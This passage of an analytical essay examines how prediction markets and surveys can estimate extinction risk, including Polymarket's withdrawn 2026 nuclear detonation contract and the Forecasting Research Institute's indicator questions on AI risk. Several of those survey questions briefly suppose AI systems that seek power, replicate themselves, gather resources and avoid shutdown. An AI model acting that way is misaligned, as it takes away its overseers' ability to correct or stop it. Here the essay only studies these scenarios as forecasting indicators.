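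Armstrong suggests markets on near misses instead, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war between nuclear powers, or an accident in a biology laboratory. These happen repeatedly and leave traders alive, so optimists would lose money as often as pessimists do. Such a market would forecast how often near misses occur, but estimating the probability of extinction also requires knowing how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe. If the plausible values run from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000, even a perfect forecast of near misses leaves the risk uncertain by a factor of 100.

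### Letting survivors judge the odds

A market on extinction could also close in 2100 and pay according to what people then think the probability had been. Traders on both sides could collect, because the market would never have to pay out after an extinction. In one Manifold trial, the question's creator promises to hold a poll in 2100, asking philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences what probability people in 2023 should have given to an AI catastrophe before 2075.

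Traders there objected that anyone who answers will know that humanity survived, and people tend to judge an event less likely once it has failed to happen. Another trader replied that people still think the Cuban Missile Crisis was very dangerous, although no nuclear war followed. Hindsight therefore needn't reduce an estimate to zero, but the estimates may still be wrong.

Survival would bias the result even if the judges had no hindsight bias at all. Suppose the world is equally likely to be safe, with a 1% risk of extinction, or dangerous, with a 50% risk. The overall risk is 25.5%. By 2100, survivors have worked out which kind of world they were in, and they honestly report 1% or 50%. Safe worlds are more likely to contain survivors, so a trader who expects to be paid only if humanity survives should give them 66% of the weight. The average report is then only 17.4%. More generally,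 if *p* is the risk that survivors would report, the result is too low by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{1-E[p]},$$

where the average and the variance are those of *p* as seen today. The bias is greatest when people are very unsure how dangerous the world is, which is the usual reason for opening such a market.

Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign to* tries to correct for survival. In 2100, a panel will describe the chance that humanity would survive from 2024 to 2100 with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, alpha and beta. The mean, alpha/(alpha + beta), gives the estimated chance of survival. Observing that humanity survived adds one to alpha, so the creator will subtract one from the panel's alpha to remove that evidence. If the panel chooses an alpha of 3 and a beta of 1, the correction raises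 the estimated extinction risk from 25% to 33%.

This correction works if the panel has learned nothing else since 2024. But in 76 years the panel would have learned a great deal, such as whether advanced AI turned out to be easy to control. A panel that was nearly certain the risk had been 50% might choose 50 for both parameters, and subtracting one would then raise the risk only to 50.5%. In the example with two kinds of world, the correction would therefore leave almost all of the gap between 17.4% and 25.5%.

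The beta question has three traders, who expect a value of 2.2. That can't be converted to a probability without the value of alpha, which traders bet on separately. Few people will wait until 2100 for mana, though paying interest could help. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes an experiment on this with markets of ten traders, all copies of the language model GPT-5.2. The experiment leaves out cautious traders because they mostly kept their money elsewhere in pilot runs. People reluctant to tie up money would be the hardest to attract to a market on 2100, so leaving out cautious traders limits what the experiment can show about such a market.

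### Forecasting the next forecast

A site can reward forecasts about whether an event will happen by 2100 without waiting until then. It can ask people to predict what probability forecasters will give the event in 2031, then reward them that year. In 2031 it asks the same question about 2036, and so on, which turns one very long forecast into about 15 short ones in which each group predicts the next group's forecast.

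The method relies on forecasters having consistent beliefs. Someone who expects to give an event a 10% probability in five years should give it 10% now, because otherwise they would be ignoring evidence they expect to see. In principle, the method works well for a nuclear war that most people would survive. Forecasters are paid whether or not the war happens, and a war before 2031 would make the later probability 100%.

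With extinction, the people who would have reported 100% are dead. Let *h* be the chance of extinction in the first five years. Then today's probability is

$$P=h+(1-h)\,E[p_{2031}\mid\text{alive}],$$

but the site can pay only for forecasts of the last term, the probability that survivors will give in 2031. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% before 2031 and at 5% afterwards if humanity gets that far. Their total is 24%, but the best-paid answer is 5%. The loss is small for someone who spreads a low risk evenly over the century. It is very large for people who think advanced AI will soon kill everyone, and these are the people whose forecasts differ most from the rest.

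Another problem is that if the last group of forecasters in the chain collects points in 2100 according to whether humanity is still alive, its best answer is a zero chance of extinction. The group before it should then predict zero, and so should every earlier group. The chain gives useful answers only if the last group reports honestly without a reward, or if forecasters today expect it to.

Small errors also build up. If each of 15 groups enters an answer 5% lower than the one it expects, the first group's answer will be less than half of what it should be. And the forecasters are predicting opinion, which can move for no good reason, as Metaculus's median for extinction did in July 2025. To predict a move like that, forecasters need to understand the site's users rather than the danger itself.

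One Manifold question uses a single step of this kind. It resolves to the median probability that AI researchers give to an "extremely bad" outcome in the next AI Impacts survey. The median was 5% in 2022. Because so many researchers choose round numbers, a trader could do well by guessing whether the median will stay at 5%, without any view about AI.

### Markets that settle on the last report

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that needs neither the outcome nor a panel of judges. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports, and report a probability. After each report, the market has a small fixed chance of closing, so nobody knows who will be last. Once it closes, it pays most traders according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final report, and pays the last *k* traders a flat fee.

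If the final report is *f*, a trader who changes the forecast from *q*ₜ₋₁ to *q*ₜ receives

$$f\ln\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}}+(1-f)\ln\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}.$$

This is the improvement in the log score, calculated with the final report instead of the outcome. If a trader raises a forecast for extinction from 2% to 5% and the final report is 6%, she earns 0.026 units. If the final report is 1%, she loses 0.022. The market can close within days, so her bet is settled whether or not extinction later happens, and she has no built-in reason to enter a low number. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament solved the same problem with a similar idea, reciprocal scoring.

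The flat fee removes an incentive to mislead. The last trader sees every earlier report, and two traders score higher when they agree on a confident forecast than when they agree on an uncertain one. A trader could therefore exaggerate her evidence to pull the final report towards certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that exaggerating no longer benefits her once enough independent evidence arrives after her report, so they score traders only against someone who reports at least *k* steps later.

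They prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else reports honestly and believes earlier reports, each trader does strictly best by doing the same. The result holds under five conditions. First, traders are rational and care only about their average winnings, and all of them know this. Second, they start from the same prior probabilities. Third, each possible piece of private evidence leads to a different forecast. Fourth, given the true answer, one trader's evidence doesn't help predict another's. Fifth, nobody's evidence is extremely weak or extremely strong.

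The number of later traders needed depends on the kind of evidence traders have. If each trader has evidence that points the right way 60% of the time, the formula that Srinivasan and colleagues give for *k* requires six later traders. But evidence about rare disasters is often a warning sign that seldom appears. If a sign appears 2% of the time when extinction is coming and 1% of the time when it isn't, the same formula requires about 16,000. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula gives a number that guarantees honesty, not the smallest one that would work.

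People who forecast extinction don't share a prior. Rational people with the same prior who keep exchanging forecasts must eventually agree, yet the tournament's superforecasters and experts argued for four months and finished at 1% and 6% respectively. If both groups traded in a self-resolving market, a trader would need to guess which group the last report would come from. Forecasters' information probably isn't independent either, because many of them have read the same books and arguments. The self-resolving market is the only one of these designs that can directly elicit a probability of extinction, but if its conditions fail, it elicits a prediction of the last trader's report instead.

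*Evidence Markets* (2026) distinguishes mathematically between a trader's belief about how the market will resolve and her belief about the event itself. In its design, traders submit evidence, and the market picks the winning answer at random, with better odds for answers that have stronger support. The probability a trader reports is her belief about how the market will resolve.

In another equilibrium, everyone repeats the first number. Nobody improves on anyone else's forecast, so all the scored payments are zero and traders have little reason to settle on this equilibrium. Srinivasan and colleagues also mention equilibria in which everyone swaps the meanings of Yes and No, but they consider these less plausible than honest reporting.

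Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, give an informal reason to expect honesty even if, as they worry, traders try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be, which is how the economist John Maynard Keynes described the stock market. To coordinate, traders need something they all notice, and the most obvious thing is the question itself. They may therefore simply answer it, much as share prices often reflect company profits even though shareholders are paid by later buyers.

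The two researchers tested this by running pairs of markets that were identical except that an outside event settled one and the market's own final price settled the other. Trading was very similar in both. But only six people took part, which the researchers say is too few for statistical conclusions. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment on their own rule and call for tests of it.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of paying for answers that nobody can check. Self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones in one experiment he covers and slightly less accurate in another. He also describes a prediction market on whether psychology studies would replicate, which its organisers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market had predicted 75% of the results correctly. None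 of the participants objected to the settlement, which is evidence that people find self-resolution fair. It isn't evidence that self-resolution keeps them honest, because they had believed they were trading in an ordinary market.

Results for related methods are mixed. In a 2014 experiment, people recruited online played a game that paid them for matching one another's reports. They quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and people on a fixed wage were more truthful. The game was easy to exploit because it was simple and repeated many times. But in a 2025 study of low-probability events, scoring people against the crowd's combined forecast made them more accurate than offering no reward, and worked about as well as the Brier score. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too limited to recommend any of these methods for use in policy, science or business.

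## Polymarket's contract on a nuclear detonation

Bets on a catastrophe that most people would survive don't need such designs, because whoever wins can usually collect. Polymarket, a real-money prediction market that uses cryptocurrency, had a question titled "Nuclear weapon detonation by…?" with separately priced contracts for three deadlines: 31 March 2026, 30 June 2026 and the end of 2026. On 3 March 2026, three days after the US and Israel attacked Iran, Polymarket posted on X that its market showed a 22% chance of a detonation in 2026. By the next morning it had deleted the post and taken the question down.

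### How much people traded

The bet was months old when Polymarket pulled it, although 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* describes it as open "for a few hours on Tuesday". Futurism dates the first listing to November 2025, and according to Struct's *Nuclear weapon detonation by June 30*, a record of trades, the June contract covered detonations from 5 November onwards. Few people were trading before the war. Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports $10,000 of bets on the Friday before the strikes and almost $244,000 on the following Tuesday.

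Press reports disagree about the total traded because it kept rising that Tuesday. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) found at least $650,000 in a cached copy of the page, and TAG24's *Polymarket takes down shocking bet on nuclear detonation after widespread condemnation* gives the same figure for Tuesday. Truthout's *Polymarket Takes Down Betting on Nuclear Detonation After Backlash* puts the total above $800,000 when the journalist David Sirota posted about the market that evening. Futurism reports over $830,000, and The Daily Dot's *Polymarket quietly pulls nuclear detonation prediction market* reports over $847,000. The lowest and highest figures differ by $197,000, which is less than people traded that day, and all of them fit a total that began the day near $600,000.

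Struct's totals are higher. It records $328,000 for the June contract, $761,000 for March in its *Nuclear weapon detonation by March 31*, and $139,000 for the end of the year in its *Nuclear weapon detonation by December 31*, about $1.23 million altogether. The sites may count trades differently. In one trade on the March contract, one trader bought 2,750 YES shares at 4.9 cents, for $135, and another bought 2,750 NO shares at 95.1 cents, for about $2,615. A site could count that trade as $135, $2,615 or $2,750. PolyPulse's *Nuclear weapon detonation by March 31?* lists $505,700 for the March contract. Struct's figure is 1.5 times that, and its total for all three contracts is about 1.5 times The Daily Dot's. A different way of counting would produce this pattern, although later trades could also explain some of the gap.

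These totals are trading volume, not the amount of money at risk, although Futurism's phrase "money on the line" suggests the latter. Someone who buys a share and resells it an hour later adds to the volume twice and has nothing at stake afterwards.

### What the 22% covered

The contracts paid YES holders if a nuclear weapon went off anywhere on Earth or in space, whether in an attack, a test or an accident. Weapons that failed to detonate didn't count, and neither did dirty bombs, which spread radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Credible news reports would settle whether an explosion was nuclear.

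Countries have detonated more than 2,000 nuclear weapons since 1945, only two of them in war. The six most recent known detonations were North Korean tests in five different years between 2006 and 2017. So five of the twenty years from 2006 to 2025 would have produced a Yes, or 25%, all from tests. But there were no known detonations in the last eight of those years. A simple rule for such runs adds one to the number of Yes years and two to the number of years, which gives (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 1 in 10.

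A price of 22% for the remaining ten months of 2026 is somewhat high by these standards, but the chance of a nuclear test could by itself explain it. Traders also had a recent reason to think about tests, because President Trump announced in late October 2025, days before the June contract's window opened, that the US would start testing nuclear weapons again.

The 22% is therefore only an upper limit on the probability that traders gave to a nuclear attack. If attacks made up a quarter of it, the probability of an attack was 5.5%, and if they made up a tenth, it was 2.2%. The price doesn't show which share is right. An attack also wouldn't necessarily lead to a nuclear war, as it might end with a single weapon used at sea or on a military base.

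Even deliberately absurd assumptions give a small risk of extinction. Suppose that every detonation was an attack and that every attack killed a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters' forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament imply roughly a 2% chance that a nuclear catastrophe of that size would kill nearly everyone, so the risk of extinction would be 22% × 2%, or 0.44%. If we instead use invented fractions and assume that a quarter of detonations are attacks and that one attack in 20 kills a tenth of humanity, the risk is 0.0055%.

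The worst outcomes also have the least influence on the price. After a war that destroyed banks and communications, YES holders would be hardly more able to collect than the winners in Manifold's extinction markets. A trader who cares only about her winnings would therefore ignore the chance of such a war and pay only for the chance of a test or a limited attack.

Forecasts of nuclear war show how different the events are. The table's last column converts each forecast to the ten months that the 22% covered, assuming constant risk.

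| Event | Forecast | Period | Probability | Over ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear detonation | Polymarket, 3 March 2026 | To the end of 2026 | 22% | 22% |
| Full-scale nuclear war | Toby Ord, 2020 | A century | 5% | 0.04% |
| More than 10% of humanity killed by nuclear weapons | Superforecasters, 2022 | To 2100 | About 4% | 0.04% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | Superforecasters, 2022 | To 2100 | 0.074% | 0.0008% |

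The risk surely varied over time, and it was probably well above average in the first week of a war in the Middle East. But ten times Ord's figure is still only 0.4%. The traders and the forecasters may not have disagreed, since one person could believe every number in the table without contradiction.

### What the three deadlines imply

A detonation by 30 June is also a detonation by the end of the year, so a detonation by the later deadline can't be less likely. The wording allowed a small exception, because the June window opened on 5 November 2025 and the other two opened on 17 December. A detonation on 1 December would have paid only the holders of June shares. By March 2026 those weeks had passed without a detonation, so any detonation that met an earlier deadline would also count for the later ones.

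Traders can profit if a contract with a later deadline is priced below one with an earlier deadline. Suppose YES cost 17 cents for June but only 15 cents for the end of the year. A trader could buy YES on the later contract for 15 cents and NO on the earlier one for 83 cents, 98 cents in total. If no weapon detonates in 2026, her NO share pays $1. If one detonates by June, her YES share pays $1. If the first detonation comes between July and December, both pay. She makes at least 2 cents in every case (before interest), and trades like hers would push the later contract's YES price up and the earlier one's down.

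The same pair of shares yields a probability for the months between the deadlines. A screenshot that The Daily Dot reproduces puts the June contract at 17% on the Tuesday when Polymarket posted its 22%. At those prices, the pair cost 22 + 83 = 105 cents. It would return $2 if the first detonation of the period fell between July and December, and $1 otherwise. The trader was in effect paying 5 cents for the chance of an extra dollar, which is a probability of 5%. Writing *P*₁ for the probability by the earlier deadline and *P*₂ for the probability by the later one, the chance of a first detonation between them is *P*₂ − *P*₁. If nothing has happened by the earlier deadline, the chance becomes

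$$\frac{P_2-P_1}{1-P_1}=\frac{0.22-0.17}{0.83}\approx 6.0\%.$$

| Prices used | Interval | First detonation in the interval | If none earlier | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 3 March to 30 June | 17% | 17% | 4.6% |
| 3 March | July to December | 5% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Last listed trades | April to June | 6.1–7.4% | 6.4–7.8% | 2.2–2.6% |

The last row uses the final trades that Struct lists, at 4.6 to 4.9 cents for March and 11 to 12 cents for June. The calculation assumes that trading in the two contracts ended at about the same time, because combining prices from different times can give badly wrong answers. For example, subtracting June's last price from Tuesday's 22% would leave 10 or 11 points for July to December, twice the figure from same-day prices.

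Tuesday's prices imply a monthly risk more than four times as high before July as after it. That makes more sense if traders mainly feared an escalation of the war, which might soon be over, than if they were mainly thinking of an American test, which would probably take a long time to prepare. This is the best evidence in the prices of what traders had in mind, but it is weak, because a June price of 14% instead of 17% would have raised the July to December figure from 5 points to 8.

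All the recorded prices rise with the deadline, as they should. This check tests only whether the prices are consistent with one another, so prices that were all triple the correct value would also pass.

### Thin trading, interest and inside information

Polymarket publicised the price of the end-of-year contract, the least traded of the three. Struct counts 365 traders on it, compared with 626 for June and 1,014 for March. Even on the March contract, 23 of the last 25 entries were for less than $20. The June price fell from 17% on that Tuesday to 11 or 12% by the last listed trades, so a newspaper could have reported a different risk depending on when it looked.

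The cost of tied-up money explains only a little of the 22%. Someone certain that nothing would detonate could buy NO for 78 cents and receive $1 ten months later, a return of about 35% a year. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, she would keep buying NO until YES fell to 3.2%. If she could earn 10%, she would stop at 7.6%. For the March contract, which had four weeks left, interest at 4% could account for a YES price of only 0.3%.

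Interest may matter more for prices already close to zero. Papermarket, which copies Polymarket's listings, shows "Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?" at 2%, with $63 million traded. A price of 2% or 3% on an end-of-year contract may therefore persist only because traders don't find correcting it worth the wait. This problem disappears near a deadline. Struct's *Nuclear weapon detonation before October* lists trades for an edition covering July to September 2025. In the last trades listed, YES cost 0.1 cents. One trader spent about $17,800 on NO shares to gain roughly $18.

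Interest can't explain why so few people bought NO at 78 cents. Perhaps the traders who noticed the offer thought the risk was high. They may also have feared that whoever was buying YES knew something they didn't.

That fear had some basis. The Block reports that the analytics firm Bubblemaps flagged several new accounts that made about $1 million by betting on American strikes against Iran shortly before they happened. According to Truthout, the *New York Times* found more than 300 bets of at least $1,000 on the day before the attack, all on a strike within the next day. At least 16 accounts that bet that day made over $100,000 each. Leaks or insider trading would produce this pattern, but so would correct guesses based on public signs that an attack was near. The stronger evidence comes from Israel, where the authorities arrested several citizens and reservists for using classified information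 to bet on strikes in the June 2025 war, according to Futurism.

Inside information makes a price more accurate when insiders trade, but outsiders can't tell when they do. One widely shared post about the nuclear contract said the market was "full of shameless insiders" and told readers to watch for a spike. On a day with $10,000 of trading, one excited amateur could have caused such a spike. Insiders would also be more useful for predicting some outcomes than others, because many engineers and officials would know about a planned test, very few people would know about a planned attack, and nobody would know about an accident in advance.

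### The case against the market, and Polymarket's defence

Many critics thought the bet was indecent. The Daily Dot quotes the prediction market analyst Dustin Gouker, who thought that "how terrible it is to let people speculate on that outcome" outweighed the small benefit of knowing the probability. The contract could be defended as a kind of insurance, which also pays out after disasters and which someone with property near a likely target might want, but it would have protected them badly because it paid as much for a test in a desert as for the destruction of their city. A more accurate price also wouldn't answer the objection that people shouldn't profit from mass death.

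Sirota objected to the incentives, writing that Polymarket would "monetize a nuclear attack" at a time when government insiders who can make military decisions might be betting. Senator Chris Murphy said that people involved in the decision to attack Iran had probably bet on it, though the betting records that the *Times* analysed don't identify anyone who did.

This worry is fairly weak for the nuclear contract, because so little money was traded on it. To make a $1 million profit on the end-of-year deadline, an official would have needed about 1.28 million YES shares. At 22 cents each, they would have cost $282,000, twice the contract's entire recorded volume, and buying so many would have raised the price steeply. This seems very unlikely to tempt anyone with authority over a nuclear attack. The timing of a test is a more realistic concern, because the contracts also paid out for tests,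 and a less senior official might be able to move one from July to June. The incentive is also greater in larger markets, and by early March users had traded over $529 million on whether the US would attack Iran.

Gouker also warned that people can send false signals through a thinly traded market. In this case, Polymarket sent the signal from its own account, presenting the price of a lightly traded contract as the chance of a detonation, days into a war in which both attackers had nuclear weapons. Even an accurate price for a detonation would have badly misled a reader who took it for the chance of nuclear war.

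Polymarket gave no public reason for the removal, but it had defended its Middle East markets in a statement on its site. It called their forecasts "invaluable" in a crisis and said that people affected by the attacks had dozens of questions that television news and X couldn't answer as well. This is a reasonable defence of a market on whether an airspace will close tomorrow, which can help someone decide whether to leave, but a poor one of the nuclear contract. A family in Tehran or Tel Aviv needed to know the chance of an attack on their city, and the contract's price also included the chance of a nuclear test on the other side of the world.

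A contract on nuclear attacks alone would have been a better answer to the family's question, but critics would have found it more offensive. The same is true of any market on a catastrophe, because the wording that makes the price most informative also makes it most obvious that people who bet on Yes are hoping for the catastrophe. Play-money questions and unpaid forecasts avoid most of the moral problem, but they give forecasters weaker incentives to be accurate.

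Removing the question was unusual. 404 Media notes that its page is gone, while many older and settled bets remain on Polymarket's site. Heavy trading alone can't have been the reason, because an earlier edition, which ended with no detonation, had attracted $3 million and 6,173 traders according to Struct's *Nuclear weapon detonation in 2025?*. The war and the publicity are better explanations. Polymarket gave up little by removing the question, since Struct records no fees on the three contracts and ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts $19.7 billion of wagers on the site's political markets since 2021.

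Kalshi, a rival exchange regulated in the US, handled a similar embarrassment differently when strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. It settled its market on his removal from power at the last traded price, under a clause that excludes payouts on a death. The clause keeps Kalshi from paying people for an assassination, but traders who expect it to apply are betting on the final price rather than on the event.

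### US rules on contracts about war

US law probably didn't force Polymarket to act. Futurism reports that the company's international site isn't subject to US trading laws, although Americans use it by disguising their location. Exchanges registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, face stricter rules.

Those rules rest on a provision that Congress added to the Commodity Exchange Act in 2010. CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) quotes it in full. The provision covers event contracts about terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, anything illegal under federal or state law, and similar activities that the Commission adds by rule. The Commission may determine that such a contract is against the public interest, and only then does the provision bar registered exchanges from listing it.

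The CFTC's own 2011 regulation used firmer language. Under the wording quoted in Milbank's *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026), an exchange "shall not list for trading" a contract that involves the listed activities. This is presumably why Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said that regulated prediction markets "are not allowed to do war markets".

The CFTC changed course several times in 2026. In February it withdrew a 2024 proposal. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) says the proposal would have treated every contract involving a listed activity as automatically contrary to the public interest. On 12 March, eight days after Polymarket's question disappeared, CFTC staff reminded exchanges of the power to block contracts on war, terrorism and assassination (The National Law Review, *Game Plan or Game Changer?*). The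 Commission asked for public comments the same day and proposed a new rule in June. It approved the final version on 4 December (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, so not before February 2027.

The new rule has no automatic ban, but EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the CFTC expects to reject contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war in the "overwhelming majority of cases". In each review, it will weigh the contract's value for hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation, unreliable settlement and misuse of confidential information. This list largely matches the considerations that Polymarket and its critics raised, but it omits indecency.

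A review may take up most of a short contract's life. An exchange can certify that a contract complies with the law and list it on the next business day. The CFTC must start its review within 10 days of listing, and the review can last 90 days. A contract that opened on 17 December and closed on 31 March would run for 104 days, so a ban could come just before it closed.

It is unclear how the rule would treat Polymarket's wording. The contracts paid out on a nuclear attack, a test or an accident. According to Gayed, a contract "involves" war only when its settlement depends on something that happens in a war. An attack by one state on another would surely qualify, but a peacetime test or accident would not. An exchange might try to list a contract on tests alone, but it would still have to certify that the contract isn't easy to manipulate, which is difficult when a few officials choose the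 date of the test.

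## Short-term yes/no questions chosen for what they say about extinction

A contract on a nuclear detonation can pay its winners, but estimating the risk of extinction from its price also requires knowing how much a detonation would change that risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has tried to measure such links for AI. It asks forecasters how likely an event is within a few years, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened. If the event would change their estimate a lot, they can watch for it and revise the estimate long before 2100.

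### How far one answer should move an estimate

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10%. She gives a warning sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030, and says that its appearance would raise the risk to 30%. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, 100 end in extinction. The sign appears in 200 futures, and 60 of those end in extinction. The other 40 extinctions must fall among the 800 futures without the sign, so if it doesn't appear, her estimate has to drop to 5%. Writing *U* for extinction and *C* for the warning sign,

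$$P(U\mid \text{not }C)=\frac{P(U)-P(U\mid C)\,P(C)}{1-P(C)}=\frac{0.10-0.06}{0.80}=0.05.$$

If a Yes would raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk, a No must therefore lower it somewhat. If she says that a No would leave her at 8%, her answers imply a risk of 12.4% today instead of the 10% she gave, and she has to change at least one of them. A 60% risk after a Yes would be inconsistent with her other answers whatever she said about a No, because the probability of both a Yes and extinction would be 12%, more than the 10% she gave for extinction overall.

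*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) built this last check into a survey, which prompted forecasters to revise impossible answers. The forecasters often struggled to be consistent at first. By the same arithmetic, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise it to 1%.

To compare questions, the institute calculates each one's *value of information*, the average improvement in a forecaster's log score on extinction from learning the answer:

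$$\text{VOI}=P(C)\,D\big(P(U\mid C),P(U)\big)+P(\text{not }C)\,D\big(P(U\mid\text{not }C),P(U)\big),$$

$$D(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

*D* is the expected loss in log score from keeping the old forecast *b* when the new forecast *a* is right. In the example it is 0.154 nats after a Yes and 0.017 after a No. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives 0.044. A question scores low if it asks about a dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen or a likely event that would hardly change anyone's mind.

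Someone whose probability of extinction starts near zero has little uncertainty to remove, so the institute also divides a question's value by the maximum possible, which is the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen. At a risk of 10%, this maximum is 0.325 nats. The warning sign provides 13.6% of it, a share that few of the real questions matched.

### From interviews to 75 questions

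Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100. They then named the events that would change that probability most, choosing only events they thought at least 10% likely, and usually gave one each for 2030, 2050 and 2070. The institute offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions. It found the experts through its funders and contacts. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk above 10%.

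Staff then turned the suggestions into 75 questions, most with full resolution criteria. One expert had imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control of some important part of their lives. The finished question, called "administrative disempowerment", resolves Yes if any of five things happens in a country by 2030. For example, it resolves Yes if AI systems stop 5% of voting-age citizens of a democracy from taking part in a national election, or cut off 10% of the population from all or part of the internet for three months.

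Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The institute used their answers, and those of staff and collaborators standing in for worried experts, to choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and 11 experts each answered a few of them. On average, the superforecasters put the risk at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. The table gives each question's average share of the maximum value.

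| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will become feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
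| Heavy AI investment, with little progress on safety | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters would learn most from questions about concrete harm, and the experts from the question about whether anyone had solved alignment. A Yes to the alignment question, meaning that no one had solved it, would raise the experts' estimates by half on average and lower the superforecasters' by a fifth, perhaps because the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned system to mean that no highly capable AI existed.

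With so few people, one answer can produce a high score. One superforecaster gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question scored 25% of the maximum for that person and an average of about 0.5% of the maximum for the other seven.

### Compared with the questions people already answer

The institute also had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions they rated in depth scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among those with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but chance could more easily explain that difference (p = 0.10). The Manifold question with the most traders in the comparison,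 about AI-made films, scored 0.00%.

The interview questions for 2030 would still have been six or seven times as informative if the person who gave the extreme answer on disempowerment had answered like the other seven. A more serious problem is that the comparison favours the interviews. The same eight superforecasters had helped to choose the shortlist with their one-minute answers, while the institute chose the sites' questions mainly for their popularity. And people who join a forecasting site to predict films aren't trying to learn about extinction, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. Interviews probably produce better indicators, but how much better is uncertain, and they take a lot of expert and staff time.

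Seven superforecasters also gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions, because rating each question separately can't show the combined effect of several answers. Their average risk estimate would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four resolved Yes and fall to about a third of that level if all four resolved No.

Their starting average had risen to 0.94%, from 0.25% in the main survey. Two people had raised their estimates about fourfold within a year, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. They may have been reacting to news or to thinking through scenarios. These changes were larger than most of the chosen indicators would have caused.

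### Two camps look for a shared test

In April and May 2023, the institute used the same measure to study a disagreement about AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the response of governments and the public to AI risk, so this small convergence wasn't all due to the debate.

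Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. They also searched for *cruxes*, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates. The table shows some of the strongest, including one about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent.

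| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of Yes | Risk after Yes | Risk after No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respected alignment researchers change their view of the risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| War between major powers | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| The same finding | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
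| Superforecasters change their view of the risk | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Progress towards technologies that could kill everyone | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people it trusts would change their minds. This is reasonable if those people would be responding to new evidence, but the question doesn't identify that evidence. Several popular topics made no difference to the median person in either group. These included whether US economic growth would average more than 4% from 2023 to 2030 and whether the government would require tests before companies release AI models.

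The METR question was the best at narrowing the gap between the groups. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expect its answer to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The effect is small because, going by the table's medians, a Yes would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold but only to 1%, and a No would barely lower the concerned group's estimate. The two groups would remain more than 20 points apart after either answer.

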